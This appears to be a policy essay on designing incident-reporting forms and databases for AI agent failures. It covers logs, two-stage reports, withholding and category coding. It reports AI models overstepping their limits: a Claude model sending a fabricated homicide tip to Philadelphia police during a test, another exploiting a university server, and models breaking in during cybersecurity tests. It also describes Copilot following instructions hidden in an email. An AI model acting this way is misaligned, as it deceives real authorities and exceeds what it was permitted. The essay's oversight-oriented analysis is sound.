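The form has no plain "other" option, and reporters can't leave a field blank. The Agent Incident Registry already has explicit values for missing information, but its coders enter them when a public source lacks the fact. With this form, someone much closer to the event would explain why the information is missing.

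Companies could paste the same explanation into every report, as some platforms do in the EU's moderation database. Requiring a detail that someone can check, such as which team has the logs, should make this harder. Some facts will stay unknown, so a company could still answer "not known yet" in its final report on an incident, but it would have to describe how it had tried to find out.

If a company leaves the model version unspecified, the report form could show a prompt like Medicare's check on unspecified codes, because the company can look up the version in its logs. The question about the cause should have no such prompt.

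### Which logs explain an agent's failure?

To find the cause of an AI agent's failure, investigators need to know what the agent saw, what it could do and what it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding, the code that connects a model to its tools.
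- Contextual factors come from the particular task. They include unclear instructions, tools with too much access and misleading information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. The term describes the agent's behavior and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person.

Cognitive errors come last in the causal chain and arise from the other two groups. A report that names only a cognitive error, such as "the agent misunderstood the request", therefore omits the underlying cause, as does a death certificate that lists only heart failure.

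Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in every report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Relevant parts of the log, without sensitive data | All inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, and timestamps |
| System | Exact model and system version, and settings that aren't sensitive | Training details and a record of changes between versions |
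| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Each attempted action, the tool's response, any errors, and how the agent got access |

Members of the public can't supply most of this, so the form needs a section that the developer completes after a user files a report.

Ezell and colleagues use the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant as an example. Based on public information, Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions in the email for a request from its user, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first explanation would be a reason to separate outside text more clearly from users' requests, and the second to change how the model responds to requests it has identified as harmful. The model's written reasoning could help investigators decide between the two explanations, although it doesn't always reflect how a model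 reached its answer.

Logs are useful only if they still exist when someone notices the incident. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when agents do risky work, such as making purchases or handling financial decisions, even if no one has reported a problem yet. Longer storage conflicts with privacy and costs more, so a rule to keep everything indefinitely would be hard to justify.

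### A worked case: the false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an automated test at Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

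The table shows how Anthropic might have completed the proposed form. The first report is a reconstruction that assumes the company had read its log but hadn't yet contacted the police.

| Question | First report, September 30 | Later report, mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Not on this list: a model sent a false tip about a real homicide to a police website | No change |
| When? | Sent July 18; discovered September 28 | Adds that police learned of it on October 7 or 8 |
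| What harm resulted? | Not known yet: the police can check whether anyone acted on the tip | None known: the tip ended up in spam and never reached investigators |
| Why did it happen? | Not known yet: the company is reviewing the log | The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, and the model was apparently producing example content (provisional) |
| Which system? | Claude Haiku 4.5, in a test with live web access | Adds the exact versions of the model, test software and web tool |
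| What evidence is there? | The log of the test | Adds the police record of the tip |
| Who was affected? | Withheld from the public: the company hasn't told the organization yet | Philadelphia Police Department |
| What did the user ask for? | Does not apply: no user was involved | No change |

The same incident could instead be recorded in one line: "Other: during a test, a model took an unintended action on an outside website." This is accurate, but it would also fit a very different case that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, in which Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it. A police department reading the line would have no reason to check its tip records, and a developer would have no reason to rule out form submissions in its own tests.

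The separate dates also clarify the police's complaint about a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine or ten to notify the police, so nearly all the delay came before discovery. A shorter deadline for notifying victims would have made little difference, whereas better monitoring could have saved more than two months. If Anthropic had deleted its test logs after 30 days, it might never have found the tip.

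The cause has several parts, each with its own remedy. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the gap in these instructions and the live web access are contextual factors. The model also apparently mistook a real police form for a place to enter sample text, which is a cognitive error. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the report had listed only "model error" as the cause, another company might have retrained its model and left its own tests connected to the internet.

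The false tip almost certainly didn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. It would also fall outside a rule that covered only unauthorized access, because anyone can use the tip form. A wider rule could require a report whenever an AI system does something to an outside person or organization that neither they nor the company had approved. This rule is untested. It would produce reports of many trivial events, so the first report needs to be short.

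### Would a longer form reduce reporting?

Some people will probably give up on a long form. The survey experiments on forced answers offer only limited support for this, because they tested the effect of requiring answers, not of form length.

A two-stage form could reduce the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 members of the public start to report an AI incident, and that 90 would finish a form with 10 questions but 60 would finish one with 40. If the database used the short form first and sent the other 30 questions later, 90 people would finish the short form and 45 of them might answer the rest.

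| Form | Incidents recorded | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 90 | 900 |
| 40 questions | 60 | 2,400 |
| 10 questions, then 30 more | 90 | 2,250 |

The two-stage form collects almost as many answers as the long one and records 30 more incidents. The real numbers could be quite different. People who run a database that accepts public submissions could measure them by randomly assigning visitors to different versions of the form and comparing the results.

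The length of a report probably matters less to a company with a legal duty to file it. Companies need two stages mainly because they don't have all the facts at first. They could file the short report within a few days of discovering an incident and the fuller one within 60 days of resolving it, which is the limit in the EU code.

Anthropic's reports on its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests show why a second report is useful. On July 30, the company disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth. The first search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and the company came across them in August while preparing material for METR. Because Anthropic didn't wait for a complete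 search, the public learned of the first three incidents about six weeks earlier than it otherwise would have, and the second report corrected the count.

The form should therefore include a question about which records the company searched and how. For its second report, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, though a Claude model might overlook the kinds of misbehavior that other Claude models produce. The database should keep both reports so readers can see what the company knew at each date.

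### What may a company withhold?

A detailed report can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that Anthropic left out the names of the organizations involved to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked it to. Anthropic also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. The security concern is a good reason to be vague about the local government website where, according to Bot Mutiny, a Claude model found working access tokens, but it seems a much weaker reason for a tip form that anyone could already use.

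Anthropic gave one explanation for all the cases, so readers can't tell which reason applied to which case. On the proposed form, a company would give a reason for each fact it withheld from the public. The authority would receive the full answer, while the public version would show "withheld", the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. For example, a company could withhold the details of a security flaw until the affected organization had fixed it. A trade secret might need protection for longer, but it would rarely justify withholding the date of the incident or the type of harm.

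Hackers could target the authority's database, so most logs should stay with the company, which would give the authority a list of the logs it has and provide them on request. Investigators would depend on the company to preserve the logs, so the rules would need to penalize deleting them after an incident. Ezell and colleagues note that no dedicated, secure system exists yet for sharing this kind of material. They also warn that if only a few officials can see the full reports, the public needs some other way to hold companies accountable, such as regular summaries of trends.

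Some companies may share more if they can stay anonymous. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's list of cases, includes two that companies shared anonymously. It also warns that public accounts often contain so little information that incidents are hard to grade. Anonymous reports work best when they leave out the company's name but keep the technical facts, though an unusual fact can still identify the company. Legal protection for prompt and complete reports could also give companies less reason to withhold information.

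### How the database assigns categories

The database can start from reporters' answers, but it also needs its own coders to classify incidents, a way to check their work and rules for changing the categories.

| Part of the database | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Broad headings that divide into narrower ones | Inferred | Coders agree more often on broad types |
| Trained central coders | Inferred | Training seems to have reduced vague causes of death, and Finland's central reviewers may have too |
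| A double-coded sample | Tested elsewhere | Second readings have exposed unreliable headings and missed cases |
| A rule for new headings | Untested | Software can find possible headings, but the thresholds are guesses |
| Versions and crosswalks | Inferred | Changes in coding have created false trends |
| Published residual shares | Inferred | Companies improved their child-safety reports after public criticism |

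Headings would have at least two levels. "False information" might divide into false information sent to an authority, to a customer and to the general public. If the coder can't tell from the narrative who received the information, they can stop at the broad heading instead of guessing. Analysts can then count all the cases of false information and see how many lack the finer detail.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out useful standards for new taxonomies. Definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, each category should have a unique identifier, and there should be enough categories to be useful but not so many that they become unwieldy. The policy also gives preference to groups that will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents. It doesn't set a minimum level of agreement between coders or require taxonomies to publish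 the share of incidents placed in catch-all categories, so a taxonomy could meet the policy and still be unreliable.

Trained coders would read each narrative and choose the headings, and the database would also keep the reporter's original choices. A language model could suggest headings to save time. For a random 10% of reports, a second person would code the narrative without seeing the first coder's answers or the model's suggestions. The database would publish the coders' agreement on each heading, because a high average can hide low agreement on a particular heading.

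The second coder should read a larger share of the reports under rare headings. If coders process 5,000 reports a year and 1% of them fall under one heading, a 10% sample will include only about five of those 50 reports. The second coder should therefore read at least 30 reports from each heading, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.

### When should a cluster become a heading?

Any fixed list can hide a new kind of failure, because reporters may put it under the nearest familiar heading. A rule for turning clusters into headings reduces this risk. It could work as follows:

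1. Every three months, software groups similar narratives from the past year in which at least one answer is "not on this list".
2. Coders read each group and discard those that share only a phrase or a writing style.
3. A group becomes a provisional heading if it has at least five reports from at least two companies. A single report is enough if the harm was severe.
4. Two coders test the new definition on reports from inside and outside the group.
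5. Coders search the older narratives, including those with specific headings, and add the new heading where it fits.
6. Once a year, the database's managers make each provisional heading permanent, merge it with another or drop it.

The requirement for two companies prevents one company's standard wording from creating a heading. The exception for severe harm keeps a rare but dangerous failure from waiting under "not on this list". The numbers are guesses. If a type of failure produces two reports a quarter, it would reach the threshold in the third quarter. A threshold of two reports would be faster but would probably create many headings that nobody used again.

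The Philadelphia case shows what the rule would miss. Anthropic put it in a group for sensitive forms that Claude submitted when it shouldn't have. Fortune describes another incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. Two incidents at one company wouldn't be enough for a heading under the rule, and neither seems to have caused severe harm. But coders could still search the explanations beside "not on this list" and find both incidents if a second company reported something similar.

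Separate questions also let an incident belong to more than one cluster. The false tip could be grouped with other unwanted form submissions under "what happened", and with other cases of vague instructions under "why". If the database allowed only one category per incident, the tip could appear in only one of these groups.

### Keeping trends when headings change

To keep data comparable from year to year, the database's managers would make permanent changes to its lists of headings only once a year and give every list a version number. Each heading would keep its identifier for good, and managers would never reuse it for another heading. A crosswalk between versions would show what happened to each heading.

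| Change | What the crosswalk can do | What else the database needs |
|---|---|---|
| New name, same definition | Match the headings exactly | Nothing |
| Two headings merged | Add the old counts together | A rule for incidents that had both headings |
| One heading split | List the possible new headings | Recoding from the narratives |
| Definition widened | Show that the years aren't comparable | Recoding from the narratives |

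Suppose 400 reports from 2026 are filed under "false information". The 2027 list splits off "false information sent to an authority", which receives 90 reports in its first year. A chart that used only the recorded headings would show a jump from 0 to 90. To correct this, coders could read a random 100 of the 400 older reports. If 15 of them fit the new heading, the estimate for 2026 is 60, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 84. The number has probably increased, but the increase could be anywhere from about 6 reports to 54.

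Today's AI incident databases are small enough that this uncertainty is avoidable. At three to five minutes per report, one person could recode all 400 in 20 to 33 hours. Sampling would be more useful for a database with hundreds of thousands of reports.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that it isn't settled whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A database could support both counts by giving each failure one entry, with a field for the number of known occurrences. Analysts could then use either count, and could still compare figures over time if the definition later changed.

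### Should the database publish each company's residual share?

Publishing how often each company gives vague answers would put some pressure on companies to improve, but it would also give them an incentive to cheat. A company could guess at causes, replace "withheld" with "does not apply", or decide that a difficult case isn't an incident. The database therefore needs to publish the results of accuracy checks alongside each company's rate of vague answers.

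The table compares two invented companies that each report 100 incidents. Auditors check a sample of the specific causes against the companies' logs.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause "not known yet" | 30 | 5 |
| Specific cause | 70 | 95 |
| Specific causes that auditors find correct | 90% | 65% |
| Estimated correct causes | 63 | 62 |
| Estimated wrong causes | 7 | 33 |

Company B identifies about as many causes correctly as Company A and gets almost five times as many wrong, yet it looks much better if the two are compared only on residual share.

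The published figure should cover only the later reports. Otherwise a company that answered "not known yet" on the first day would look worse than one that guessed. Each of the four non-answers also needs its own total, because a high number of "not on this list" answers may result from poor headings in the database. Comparisons between companies should also account for how hard their incidents are to investigate, for example with an adjustment like the one researchers made for hospitals with different patients.

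Accuracy checks can't detect incidents that a company never reported. To find those, the authority would have to compare the reports with other sources, such as news stories, users' complaints and the records of affected organizations. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their files for more than two months, but they didn't know an AI model had sent it.

Percentages could also mislead when a company files only a few reports. If it files four and one has an unknown cause, its residual share is 25%. If two of the four have unknown causes, the share is 50%. For small numbers of reports, the database should publish counts instead of percentages.
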